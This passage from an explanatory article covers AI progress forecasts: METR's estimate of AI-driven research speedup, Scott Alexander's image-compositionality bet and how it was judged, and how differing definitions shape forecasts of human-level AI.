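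The new estimate relies on METR's November report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's plausible range for the total speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end, AI's share would make progress only about 1.24 times as fast.

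That still surprised many specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's redactions make METR's figure hard for outsiders to check.

The 65% figure averages many quantities during 2025, while the five-month figure compares one quantity at one company in late 2026, so the two are compatible. Naam finds that a third quantity, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. Whether AI 2027 is ahead of events or behind them depends on which of these quantities matters most for automating research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,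 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the team behind AI 2027, acknowledges that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would amount to an Automated Coder.

### The bet on five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn within three years to combine objects as a prompt specifies. Vitor thought this would require a real internal model of the world. Under the terms given in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best generator available on June 1, 2025 would make ten pictures for each of five prompts, including a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if at least one picture was correct "in every particular" for three of the five prompts. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

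These terms were generous in that a generator had to draw such scenes correctly only some of the time. One that got each picture right only 7% of the time would have about an even chance of producing a correct one in ten attempts, and so of winning the bet. At 20%, it would win about 99% of the time.

| Date | Generator | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
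| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to another reader |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed that he had won. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company whose staff evaluate AI output, checked the pictures. Its evaluators accepted only the cat in a top hat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball, which was meant to be red, looked orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited.

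Other forecasters also expected progress too soon. On the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people gave a combined 90% chance that an image generator would meet the bet's terms during 2023, as judged by Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI. None did. Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reports that the cat in one prompt was right in nine pictures out of ten, but that other prompts failed on small details.

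The scores for Imagen 3 show how much the rules left to the judge. Alexander credited it with three of the five prompts, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited it with four, using only four pictures per prompt. By June 2025 the disagreement no longer mattered, because GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern still had to decide whether the ball was red, and accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

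Alexander was wrong about 2022 but right about 2025, though it is less clear what his win proves. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the agreed terms but denies that AI has mastered composition in general. Alexander's own next test supports that denial. He asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a set headline, and a raven holding a key, and GPT-4o didn't get it quite right. Even if five prompts represent a skill well when they are written, models can pass them before mastering the skill.

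### What the current forecasts are about

Forecasts in 2026 for "human-level" AI range from now to the end of the century. Part of this range comes from the definitions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it already exists |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather fire all its human AI researchers than give up AI | Likely in 2027 |
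| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
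| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Metaculus forecasts "weakly general AI" for August 2028, later than its earlier forecast of 2027, though nobody can call the forecast wrong until the event happens. The system must pass a strict Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. General models can already do some of this. The date is partly a forecast of when someone will run all four tests on one system, so it is a poor guide to when AI will become useful for most work.

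The poll's 22% also calls for caution because Cybernews questioned only 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. "A wide range" of tasks is also a much less demanding standard than every task, and each respondent could decide how wide that range had to be.

Company forecasts can be even vaguer. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to give the prediction a precise meaning before estimating its probability at about 6%.

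People can easily leave out a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that the kind of AI they were forecasting would arrive before 2100, and their median of 2050 applies only if it does. Their forecast therefore implies a 40% chance, half of 80%, that it will arrive by 2050. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they also call for one. If companies or governments do slow development and 2027 passes uneventfully, that won't show whether the forecast was any good.

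Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. AI that can automate all white-collar work is close to AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the first a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the forecasts from the institute's experts imply about 40% for the second by 2050, a difference of more than 20 years about nearly the same event. The experts answered before METR's November report, which may have changed some minds, but even people who take the report seriously disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people now revising their dates should have done so months earlier.
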